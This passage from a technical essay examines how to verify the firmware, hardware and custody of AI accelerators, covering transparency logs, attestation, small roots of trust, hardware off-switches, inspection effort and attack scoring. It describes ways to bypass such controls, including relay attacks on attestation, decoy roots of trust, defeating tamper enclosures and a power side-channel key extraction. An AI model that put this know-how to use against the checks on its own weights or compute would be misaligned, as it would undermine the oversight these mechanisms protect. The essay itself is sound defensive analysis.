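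ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that an earlier attack, in March, had added code to the published package that was not in LiteLLM's public source repository. Rebuilding the package from the repository would have exposed the difference. Instead, a researcher noticed the attack when the malicious code badly disrupted his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

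As the October attack shows, a computer enforcing two-person approval can check only that two accounts approved, not that two people did. Reviewers of critical firmware should have to confirm each approval with a physical security key, so that stolen login details aren't enough to approve anything.

### Signatures, public logs and secure boot

A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that other customers received the same file. A vendor under pressure from a government, or a thief with the vendor's key, could sign a special version and send it to one data centre.

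A public log makes it harder for an attacker to get a special version of the firmware installed. An independent organisation runs a list that anyone can read, and the vendor adds the hash of every release to it. Nobody should be able to change or remove existing entries. Before installing the firmware, the data centre checks that the firmware's hash is on the list. The attacker must therefore either log the special version, where someone may notice it, or fail the data centre's check.

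The data centre can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each stage, and the data centre recalculates the final one. For a log with *n* entries, the proof needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* of these hashes, or 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion.

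A dishonest log operator could show one version of the log to the target and another to everyone else, so independent monitors need to compare the versions they see. A log also gives little protection when everyone receives the same bad file, as happened with LiteLLM.

The accelerator makes its own check when it starts through secure boot, a chain of signature checks like the one on the H100. Secure boot will accept anything a thief has signed with the real key, and it will also accept old versions unless the device enforces a minimum version.

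### Attestation and its limits

The owner can use attestation to find out which firmware the accelerator accepted. In a common design, each piece of startup code hashes the next piece before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. The device cannot simply overwrite this register. It can only combine the old value with the new hash:

new value = *H*(old value, hash of the next piece)

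*H* is a hash function. Malicious code that loads later cannot remove the earlier entries, because finding inputs that return the register to the right value is computationally infeasible. The owner sends the device a random number, which the device signs together with the register's value so that an attacker cannot replay an earlier answer.

An attacker can still use a compromised machine to relay an attestation request to a genuine accelerator elsewhere and return the genuine answer. Educated Guesswork's *Do you know what your computer is running?* explains the usual defence, an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested program, so that the machine in the middle cannot read the data sent over it. The owner then knows which code is receiving the data, but not necessarily which rack that code is running in.

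Small processors elsewhere in the machine are another difficulty. An attacker who reprograms the one in a storage drive, for example, could show clean files to an inspector and supply malicious ones when the computer starts. A certificate should therefore list which parts of the server the attestation covers. Attestation also mostly describes the code as it was when it loaded, so the reported values may not change if an attacker exploits a flaw an hour later.

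The main limitation of attestation is that it shows which code is loaded but not whether that code is sound. A server with the XZ backdoor could have passed every check because it would have been running exactly the file its distributor released.

### Three levels of transparency

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes connecting attestation with review. Reviewers sign a statement about one exact program file and put it in a public log. Users look up the hash their machine reports to see who has reviewed that file.

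| Level | Who reviews the code | What else the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor's own staff | A signed endorsement of each file, and a public log |
| 2 | Outside experts to whom the vendor gives access, as well as its own staff | A reproducible build or a trusted builder, and a record of how to build the file |
| 3 | Anyone who wants to, as well as the vendor's staff and ideally outside experts | Public source code |

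Level 1 is self-certification, but the vendor cannot later deny having released a file. Level 2 is closest to certification by a laboratory, and it links the inspected version to the machine in use, which ordinary audits often fail to do. Amazon, for example, published an outside audit of Nitro, the system that isolates customers in its cloud, but customers had no technical guarantee that the audited design matched the one in its data centres.

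The levels describe who reviewed the code but not how thoroughly. Level 3 is not necessarily more secure than Level 2, since an open project may attract no competent reviewers. A certification body could correct this by setting the depth of review itself and publishing its certificates in the log.

The proposal includes a survey of non-experts, with 758 in the final analysis. They were least comfortable using an app that nobody had reviewed. After a short explanation they were most comfortable with Level 2, but after a longer one three quarters preferred Level 3 to Level 2. The survey is evidence that people value outside review, but it can't show whether such review makes a system safer. The preference for Level 3 also seems to depend quite heavily on the explanation people receive.

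All three levels assume that the hardware is correct, because no method for matching a chip to its design is as certain as a reproducible build is for software. Buyers have to rely partly on knowing where the chip has been.

### Custody from the factory to disposal

Custody starts with the chip's identity key. Even if the chip generates its own key, as Flashbots recommends, the manufacturer normally keeps a registry of the matching public keys. Someone who can add an entry to the registry can make a fake device look genuine, so inspectors should examine how the factory maintains the registry as well as how the chip generates the key.

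Flashbots would identify each chip by combining a random number generator on the chip with a physical unclonable function. The latter is a circuit that derives a key from tiny variations between chips that the factory cannot control or copy. The chip could generate its random key after the buyer receives it, so the packaging and testing companies never handle a chip with that key inside. The buyer would still need proof from the factory that the new key belongs to a genuine chip.

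The vendor can close the shipping box with numbered seals and send the buyer the seals' numbers and photographs separately. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the box, but an intact one is weaker evidence that nobody did, because a skilled attacker may be able to open and reclose the seal or replace it with a copy.

When the accelerators arrive, the buyer should request an attestation from each one and compare its identity with the vendor's list for that shipment. An unknown identity suggests a counterfeit, and the same identity on two devices means someone has copied a key. This check will not find a trojan in a genuine chip or an extra component on its circuit board. The NIST catalogue on which Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft lists reasons for a physical inspection, including changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller.

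Repairs can invalidate an inspection, because a technician may replace a board, load different firmware or leave a debugging port open. The owner should treat a repaired accelerator as a new delivery and inspect it again. Educated Guesswork describes how Maricopa County in Arizona replaced voting machines that had not been properly secured during an outside audit, because nobody could be sure what had happened to them. Replacing accelerators for the same reason would be expensive, but for the few that hold the most valuable models it may be cheaper than a thorough inspection.

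Before an accelerator leaves for repair or disposal, the owner should erase its keys and any stored data, and destroy any parts it cannot erase. The registry should also cancel a discarded chip's identity. Otherwise somebody could recover the chip and use it to answer attestation requests on behalf of a fake machine. The SL5 draft mentions disposal only in passing and adds no rules of its own for repair, which is surprising given the attackers it is meant to address.

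### When the product changes

A certificate names one version, and firmware changes often. The certification body can respond to an update in three main ways.

A certification scheme can require a full re-evaluation of each new version. This gives the strongest assurance and suits a new chip or its permanent startup code, but it is too slow for ordinary firmware. If a vendor releases an update every month and an evaluation takes six weeks, the newest version will never have a certificate.

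When a certified product is updated, the laboratory can review only what changed. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor describes each change and its effect on security. For a minor change, the certification body can extend the certificate without another evaluation. For a major one, the laboratory evaluates the product again but reuses earlier results where it can. S.A.F.E. reviews of new versions work in a similar way. But small changes accumulate. If each update rewrites a random 3% of the code, ten updates will have changed about 26% of it, so the standard should require a full review once the changes since the last one reach a set total.

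The certification body can also certify the vendor's process. IEC 62443-4-1, for example, is a standard for how makers of industrial control equipment develop and update their products securely. A certified vendor can release an update without waiting for anyone's approval. But the certificate covers how the vendor usually works, not the code in a particular update, and a dishonest employee can follow the process while adding a backdoor.

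The choice is hardest when somebody finds a serious flaw in a certified version. If the rules require buyers to run certified firmware, they have to keep the version that attackers now know how to break. In general, they should install the fix, because the certificate was evidence that experts had found no serious flaw, and that evidence is now out of date.

Updates are also a good way to deliver an attack, which strengthens the argument for waiting to install them. LiteLLM's malicious release was available for less than three hours, so a user who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it. Waiting makes sense for routine updates, which can go through review first, but much less sense when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update fixes.

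EUCC, the European scheme, has a sensible compromise. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. The vendor can then release a patch for a critical flaw while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product, provided it submits the patch within five working days.

A standard for accelerators could go slightly further by using the public log. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* suggests that a vendor's endorsement could include a signed promise of an outside review by a given date. The log would show the patch as provisional until then. Endorsements could also expire after a few weeks, so a vendor could withdraw a flawed version by not renewing its endorsement. If the review date passes with no certificate, the buyer's software could warn the operator or stop sending model weights to that accelerator. Stopping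 automatically would be risky if thousands of machines lost their certificates on the same day, so the standard should require vendors to keep an earlier safe version ready, if there is one.

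## Making critical components small enough to inspect

Experts can closely inspect a small program or a small area of a chip, but not a whole driver or accelerator. Designers can therefore leave the large component as it is and use a small component, which experts can read in full, to protect whatever matters most. Engineers call this shrinking the trusted computing base.

### How a small device can guard a large one

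Suppose a company wants to be sure that nobody can copy a model's weights, which take up a terabyte, out of a server. It could put a small device on the server's only network cable that lets through no more than a gigabyte a day. Even an attacker who controlled everything inside the server would then need almost three years to get the weights out. Experts would only have to inspect this device, whereas inspecting the accelerators, the firmware, the driver and every package would take years.

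This works only if the cable is the only way out. A forgotten maintenance port or a hidden radio transmitter would make the device useless, however well experts had inspected it. The inspectors therefore need to examine the small component closely and check that the large one cannot bypass it.

Isolation inside a computer is harder to check than a cable. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read memory the operating system had correctly marked off limits. Reading the operating system's code would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Whatever enforces the isolation is itself critical, so inspectors have to inspect it too.

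Critical components can often be small. Linux has millions of lines of code, but some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have tens of thousands, and the seL4 kernel is smaller still.

A small component can also check a large one's answers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a design in which a circuit called the sentry sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The processor sends the sentry a record of the steps it took. The sentry repeats the arithmetic, checks that nobody has altered the data in memory, and holds back any output until the steps that produced it have passed these checks. The processor still does the complicated work of fetching data and scheduling instructions. The prototype sentry took 3,543 lines of design code. At the rates Fagan recommended for software, four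 people could inspect that code in about 270 hours of combined work.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

The root of trust is a good place to start, because it is critical but performs few functions. Two open-source designs are well known. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chip makers can build into their processors and accelerators. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019, and its first product is a separate chip on the circuit board.

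Caliptra and OpenTitan each have a simple 32-bit processor surrounded by circuits for cryptography. The permanent startup code must fit into 32 kilobytes in the first OpenTitan chip and 48 kilobytes in the first version of Caliptra. The 48 kilobytes can hold at most about 25,000 machine instructions. Anyone can download the circuit descriptions and the code. But neither project can publish everything in a finished chip, because some analogue circuits, the memory blocks and the final layout usually belong to the chip maker, its suppliers or the factory. Those analogue circuits can include the random number generator, an obvious target for a hardware trojan.

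Small components still have flaws. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, which is about as small as a useful root of trust gets. In 2022 a team that included OpenTitan developers studied what an attacker could achieve by disturbing signals in OpenTitan's encryption circuit. They found serious weaknesses in a version without protection against such faults, designed defences and contributed them to the project. Open designs make this kind of work much easier because outsiders don't need permission, and every future chip that uses the design can benefit.

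An accelerator may not contain Caliptra even if its maker supports the project. The H100, for example, went on sale before Caliptra was finished. OpenTitan is best known for its use in Chromebook laptops rather than in accelerators. A standard should require vendors to state which root of trust, and which version of it, each accelerator uses.

After examining a root of trust such as Caliptra, inspectors would have to check how it is connected to the rest of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a root of trust could be a decoy. A genuine Caliptra block could answer every request correctly while a different processor on the same chip started arbitrary firmware. In some configurations, another part of the chip calculates the firmware's hash and passes it to Caliptra, which signs what it receives. That part is then in the trusted computing base, even though Caliptra's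 public code does not include it.

### A warhead detector with a 1970s processor

Rival states find it harder to agree on an open design when both must trust the same device. Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for about thirty years. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, foreign inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real. A detailed measurement of its radiation would prove this but could also reveal how to build one. Researchers have proposed an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurement and shows the inspectors only a green or red light.

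Neither the inspectors nor the host wants the other to supply the machine. A machine built by the inspectors might secretly record the measurement. According to Alexander Glaser in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a host that builds the machine and controls the room can make "a machine that always gives you a green light".

Researchers first tried to solve this with simple modern electronics. Cankaya describes CIVET, which ran jointly developed software on hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS, which used custom hardware for a single comparison. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a cheaper prototype that has as few parts as possible and compares an object's gamma radiation with a template from a trusted reference item. None of these efforts produced a widely accepted machine, because it was difficult to show that the electronics had no hidden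 switches.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor that people can understand completely. The chip, which ran early home computers such as the Apple II, has about 3,500 transistors, and its features are large enough to see through an ordinary microscope. NVIDIA's Rubin has roughly 96 million times as many transistors. According to Hackaday (2018), both sides can buy the computer independently, and the added circuit board, which turns the detector's signal into numbers, uses simple parts that are easy to verify.

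The processor's age also helps, because its designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. But this applies only to chips made back then. A 6502 made last year could contain a backdoor, so inspectors would still need to look inside some of the chips.

Inspectors cannot take apart the machine that measured the warhead, because the host would worry that it had stored secrets. Arms-control researchers therefore recommend joint random selection. The host supplies many identical machines, and a draw that neither side can control determines which one measures the warhead and which ones the inspectors may take home and dismantle.

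Suppose that, of ten machines, one is chosen at random for use and four for dismantling. A host that tampers with one machine has a 10% chance that it is the one used. Tampering with two raises the host's chance of success only to about 11%, because inspectors may dismantle the other one, and tampering with more lowers it. Dismantling all nine spare machines would hardly help, since a host that altered one machine would still succeed 10% of the time. Supplying more machines helps a lot, since the host's best chance falls below 4% with a hundred machines and ten dismantled. These figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered machine when they open it, which is a reasonable hope for a 6502 but much less so for a modern processor.

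A certification body could use the same random draw for small devices, but it would need a faster processor, because a 6502 is far too slow to monitor even one network cable from an AI server.

### Letting each side trust its own chips

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, concludes that rival states should mostly stop trying to make advanced chips that both can trust. In the proposed design, each side relies on chips it made itself. The two sides share only simple parts, such as a splitter that uses two touching glass cores to copy the light in an optical fibre. Existing accelerators continue to run the AI.

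The design would let one state check what another does with its AI data centres. It works as follows:

1. Small devices called network taps sit on the cables in and out of a group of accelerators. They hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state.
2. A splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the tap sends. The owner recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap is not leaking secrets.
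3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The owner feeds the data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. Each side trusts one of these computers, and a third party trusts another.
4. The computers each repeat the AI calculation and check that it matches the record and follows the agreed rules. No result leaves until they all agree.

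The third and fourth steps would be impractical on tiny processors alone, so a small trusted device hands the heavy calculation to an ordinary accelerator. The device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the owner claims to have got. A compromised accelerator therefore cannot copy that answer, and has to do the calculation correctly to produce a match.

Guards, cameras and sensors replace deep inspection of silicon. They monitor who enters, which devices people touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors check samples of the cables and optical parts, and can swap out a part and take it to a laboratory at short notice.

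All this assumes an opponent who wants to stay hidden, since a state that did not mind getting caught could throw the inspectors out. To stay hidden, the opponent has to avoid detection every time, so the inspecting state can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them.

Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya presents it as a working draft. The draft leaves open how to install and power the taps securely. The repeated calculations have to match exactly, so the owner must record details such as the software versions and how many requests each accelerator processed together. Even then, an accidental fault could cause a mismatch, so the two states would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

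### Guarantee processors and off-switches

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, FlexHEG, that moves the checking next to the accelerator. It seals each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor, through which all the accelerator's data and instructions must pass. The guarantee processor could, for example, sign a statement that a training run stayed below some limit without revealing anything else about the run. It could also stop the accelerator from breaking a rule.

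Inspectors would read the guarantee processor's open design and code, and compare randomly chosen chips with that design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests two ways to make this easier. One is to use a chip whose circuits are configured after manufacture, because its regular structure makes odd features easier to spot. The other is to buy three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and use the output that most of them agree on.

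But the guarantee processor may not stay small. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If it needed a proportional share of Blackwell's 208 billion transistors, it would have about a billion. Experts could read its design code, but imaging every transistor in a sample of chips would be a large job.

The enclosure is probably weaker than the processor. A typical design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and when someone cuts the mesh, the device erases its keys or destroys the accelerator. The enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can defeat the best current enclosures, though nobody outside those states knows what this would cost per chip. Enclosures that only reveal tampering would be easier to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*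 (Ansari, 2026) argues that revealing tampering is the right goal for treaties, as it is in nuclear inspections. Revealing tampering would not be enough for a rule that must keep working after a state decides to break it openly.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks through the accelerator instead of relying on one processor or enclosure. Each block performs a simple job that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right, and starts with no permission to work. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to an authorising body, and the body signs the number if it approves. The block checks the signature and allows a fixed number of operations, then stops until it gets another approval.

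Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. The blocks contain only a public key, so photographing one reveals no secret.

Experts could read one block in full, but that would not confirm that the off-switch works. If some route through the accelerator has no block on it, an attacker can run programs that use only that route. Petrie would have auditors check the layout for such routes and take apart a sample of finished chips. Inspectors would therefore still have to examine the full layout of an accelerator, although only to trace its connections. Copies of one block also share the same mistakes. Petrie would mix several types of block, which protects against a single flaw but gives inspectors more designs to read.

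The table compares what inspectors would have to do under each approach.

| Approach | What experts read in full | What else they must check |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra or OpenTitan | The public circuit design and code | Its connections to the rest of the machine, and the parts that are not public |
| MIRI's design | The taps and comparison devices, each by the side that relies on it | The shared optical parts, the cabling, and ways for data to leave unnoticed |
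| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, its rules and its update process | The enclosure, and whether any data can bypass the processor |
| Embedded off-switches | One block of each type | Whether the blocks control every useful route through the chip, and who holds the signing keys |

Ansari also considers adapting the counters that accelerators already use to measure their own activity. This would be the cheapest option, but the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so they would work much better for checking a cooperative cloud company than a hostile state.

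### What the smaller component costs

The extra devices can slow the accelerator down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other accelerators would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting everything between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do this more efficiently. Checking only the ordinary network connection would take about 0.5%, but it would reveal much less of what the accelerator is doing. For comparison, Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

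The delay may be a bigger drawback. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to replace other accelerators in leading AI development. Replacing the network card with a version that does the checking could be faster, but large cloud companies would have to give up or adapt their own network hardware.

Every added device also needs a connection, which an attacker may be able to use. For instance, a guarantee processor in a spare slot might need to read the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks outside devices from doing this, and an exception would open a new route to the model's weights. A mistake in the off-switches, or a thief who destroyed the signing keys, could also stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

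Physical protection is expensive for as long as the machine is in use because guards need wages, and inspectors with access to the building could become spies. Sealing many accelerators into one enclosure would be cheaper than sealing each separately, but if one part failed, the owner might have to open the enclosure or leave the part broken. MIRI's design sensibly limits the guarding by concentrating the most sensitive work in perhaps three racks of computers. But those computers handle complete model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

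Small components cannot perform every critical function. A small device can check an accelerator's answers by having other hardware repeat a sample of them, and it can protect secrets to some extent by limiting what data leaves. But it cannot keep a sabotaged accelerator working, and it cannot easily detect whether someone is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya would assign this detection to AI systems inside the isolated computers. Those systems would then be part of the trusted computing base, even though they are neither small nor easy to understand.

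A standard should ask the vendor which property it claims to protect, which small component protects that property, and what that component relies on. If the vendor cannot show that the isolation holds, the laboratory should treat the large component as critical and inspect it too. Line count would be a poor test of whether a component is small enough to inspect, since 3,500 lines of an unusual circuit can be harder to understand than 10,000 lines of ordinary code.

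## Measuring the rigour of inspection against complexity

*Trustless Computing Paradigms* requires "extreme" security review in relation to complexity for every critical component. This amounts to a ratio of the rigour of the inspection to the complexity of the component. The ratio matters because two weeks of expert reading would be generous for a thousand lines of startup code but almost worthless for a driver with a million.

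The principles give no units for rigour or complexity and no minimum ratio between them that a component has to reach. The full version divides rigour into the intensity, competence and "expected altruism" of the work. A certification body could count hours to measure intensity and set tests to measure competence, but altruism would be much harder to measure. The two versions also differ on the budget of the attackers that reviewers have to outdo, which is tens of millions of dollars in the short version and hundreds of millions in the full version. A standard that matched effort to the attacker's budget could therefore require ten times as much work under the full version as under the short one.

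A companion essay, *From the Zero Trust approach to the Trustless Computing Paradigms*, argues that nobody needs to invent anything new, because commercial aviation, nuclear power and paper-based elections already succeed through transparency, well-tested components and minimal complexity. Aviation has a useful test for complexity, but it isn't a ratio.

### Counting complexity

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, and they predict reading time fairly well. But some lines are much harder to understand than others, and a programmer can write the same check on one line or on five. The total also depends on which code is counted. Reviewers of online voting software for the NSW Electoral Commission in Australia recommended that the supplier, Scytl, distribute only the necessary parts of the code. If a vendor includes unnecessary code, reviewers can read many lines without reading anything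 important.

In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed measuring a program's complexity by counting its branches. For an ordinary function, its cyclomatic complexity is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. An accelerator's startup check on signature, version and debugging contains three decisions, so its complexity is four. This is also the minimum number of tests the check needs at aviation's Level A.

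Cyclomatic complexity grows much more slowly than the number of routes through the code. Ten checks in a row have a complexity of 11 but up to 1,024 routes, and thirty checks have a complexity of 31 but more than a billion routes. McCabe suggested a limit of 10 for each function, but programmers can meet it by splitting long functions without making the program simpler. The computer scientist Martin Shepperd concluded in 1988 that the measure was often no better than counting lines of code. The measure also fails when a program's behaviour comes from its data. A language model would look simple because the code that runs it is mostly a fixed series of multiplications.

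Attackers have to start at an interface, so the number of commands, data formats and connections that outsiders can reach is a better measure of a component's exposure. A device with 40 commands has 64,000 possible sequences of three, and some flaws appear only in one of them. But an accelerator interface that accepts whole programs from users should count for far more than a command that reads the temperature.

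Security engineers often count only privileged code, the part that has access to whatever needs protection. The number of privileged lines is probably the best single measure of how much inspectors have to read. However, the count is reliable only if the remaining code is properly isolated from what needs protection, and the discovery of a flaw like Meltdown can show that the count was far too low.

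A chip's transistor count is easy to find but rather misleading as a measure of complexity. One megabyte of on-chip memory has about 50 million transistors, roughly 14,000 times as many as a 6502 processor, but most of them are in copies of a single six-transistor cell. An inspector reviewing the design has to understand that cell only once, but one looking for tampering can't assume the copies are identical, because a factory could have altered any of them. The number of different circuits is therefore a better measure for design review, and the area of silicon is a better measure for imaging.

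### Aviation's test for simple hardware

DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronics, classifies a device as simple or complex by whether engineers can verify all of it, rather than by counting. *AC 20-152A* (2022), published by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains the test. A custom device is simple only if tests and analyses together can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". Every other custom device is complex and has to go through the full process.

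The European regulator, EASA, uses the same test. Its *AMC 20-152A* (2020) bases the assessment on how many functions and interfaces the device has, how simple they are, how the device processes data, and whether its blocks work independently. For digital circuits, assessors also consider the number of independent clocks, the signals that time a circuit's operations. Data passing between circuits with different clocks can arrive at the wrong moment, a fault that ordinary tests seldom reproduce.

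A circuit that compares two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all in well under a second. A circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The larger circuit may still count as simple, because software can prove that it is correct for every input without testing each one. Checking a circuit becomes much harder if it stores information, since its output may then depend on earlier inputs, and each stored bit can double the number of cases to check.

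The foreseeable conditions in a security standard would have to include anything an attacker could arrange, such as a sudden drop in voltage or a series of commands that no genuine driver would send. Some devices that are simple enough for an aircraft would fail this stricter test. A standards body could use the test to decide what kind of evidence to demand. If a component passes, the laboratory should verify all of it. If it fails, the certificate should state that the inspection was incomplete and estimate how much it missed.

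### Hours, coverage and proof

Rigour is easiest to measure in hours. A common rate for careful reading is about 150 lines of code an hour, slightly faster than Fagan recommended. The table shows how long one person would take to read some code once at that rate, assuming 1,600 working hours a year.

| Code | Lines | One reader, reading once |
|---|---|---|
| TrustGuard's sentry circuit | 3,543 | 24 hours |
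| Firmware for a small root of trust | 10,000 | 67 hours |
| A large driver | 1 million | 4.2 years |
| A driver with its libraries | 10 million | 42 years |

The sizes in the last three rows are illustrative. Fagan's full method, with a team of four, would take about eleven times as long.

Even if a vendor paid for all 42 years, the largest component would get less scrutiny than the smallest, because reviewers also have to check how the parts of a program affect one another. If each part has 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has 10 parts and 45 possible pairs, while a program of 10 million lines has 10,000 parts and about 50 million pairs. The parts in most of those pairs should not affect each other, but reviewers have to confirm that. A standard should therefore require more hours per line for larger components, unless the vendor can show that their parts are isolated from one another.

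The number of audits a product has had is a poor substitute for the hours spent inspecting it. Voatz, an American company that makes an app for voting by phone, had four security assessments in 2018 and 2019 (Trail of Bits, *Voatz Security Assessment*, 2020). The security company Trail of Bits then became the first to examine the platform with access to its core server and backend software. It reported 79 findings (Trail of Bits, *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform*, 2020) and published the effort involved, which was 12 weeks (Trail of Bits, *Voatz*, 2020). At 150 lines an hour, one person could read roughly 55,000 lines of code in that time. If every laboratory published its inspection effort, a buyer could compare it with the size of the product.

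Coverage is the share of the code that tests have run or that people have read. Low coverage is strong evidence that an inspection missed something, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that it didn't, as the old flaw in FFmpeg showed. Coverage is also little help in finding code that should exist but doesn't. If a programmer forgot to check the firmware's version, the tests can run every line without anyone noticing that the check is missing.

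A proof gives far stronger evidence for the properties it covers, but it takes far more work. The seL4 team wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for its kernel's 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The 11 person-years come to about two hours per line of C, roughly 300 times as long as reading it once. When a new feature changed less than 5% of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year.

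Adding hours of proof to hours of reading would make no sense, because proof can rule out a whole class of errors and reading can't. The length of a proof is also a bad measure of rigour, since a skilful proof may be shorter than a clumsy one. A laboratory should report the properties proved, the exact version of the code, and the proof's assumptions.

### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria laboratories also measure how hard a product is to break. For smart cards and similar chips, they give points to each attack that works. The points are meant to express the total effort the attack requires, according to *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A more difficult attack gets more points, and the attack with the fewest points determines how strong the product is.

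The laboratory scores each attack in two phases. Identification means finding the attack and making it work for the first time. Exploitation means repeating it on another device, perhaps with instructions posted online. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) explains that the final score is the sum of both phases, because together they make up the complete attack.

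Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack on a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip. The attack extracts a key for AES, a standard encryption method. The attacker records the chip's power use during many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key, and calculates how the power use should vary if the guess is right. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can recover a 16-byte key one byte at a time with at most 4,096 guesses.

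| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples of the chip | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26. On a scale presented by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, 16 to 20 points mean the product withstands attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. If no attack on the chip scores lower, the chip is good enough for EAL5 but not for EAL6. T-Systems, a German technology company, gave only 23 points to an attack that uncovers the metal lines inside a chip and reads secret data from them.

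The six points for knowledge deserve less trust than the others because they depend on how closely the vendor guards information about the design. If that information leaked, the score would fall to 20 and the same chip would drop from moderate to basic. A vendor that publishes its design loses these points immediately, even though outsiders can then help to find flaws. For attackers like those in the SL5 draft, who have had decades of access to the industry, a standard should score every attack as if the design were public.

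Attack scores also go out of date. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explains that smart cards have their own table of points partly because attacks on them develop extremely quickly, and powerful ones are not necessarily costly. An attack that takes an expert a month can suddenly become easy if someone releases a free program that performs it. The certificate should therefore give the date of the score, and the certification body should ask for a new score when a much easier method appears.

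Another weakness is that laboratories can score only the attacks they think of. A product with a high score may be very secure, or its inspectors may have overlooked an easy attack.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

The number of flaws found in a review is hard to interpret, since a long list could mean that the reviewers were good or that the product was bad. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (2022), Haines, Pereira and Teague found that clearer documentation had exposed many problems already present in earlier versions, but they concluded that the review was still adding open questions faster than it settled them. A certification body should not certify a product in that state, however many hours the reviewers have spent.

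Reviewers can estimate how many flaws remain with a method that biologists use to count fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and count how many are already marked. For code, two reviewers work separately, then count how many flaws appear on both their lists.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 flaws, or two thirds. If the first reviewer found two thirds of all the flaws as well, the total is:

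20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. With numbers this small, the total could easily be as high as 36 even if the method's assumptions hold.

The method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice some flaws are much harder to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. For example, a component might have 40 flaws, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average each finds 20 flaws, about 16 of them on both lists, and the formula gives a total of about 24. The reviewers would conclude they had found nearly all the flaws, although about 16 remained.

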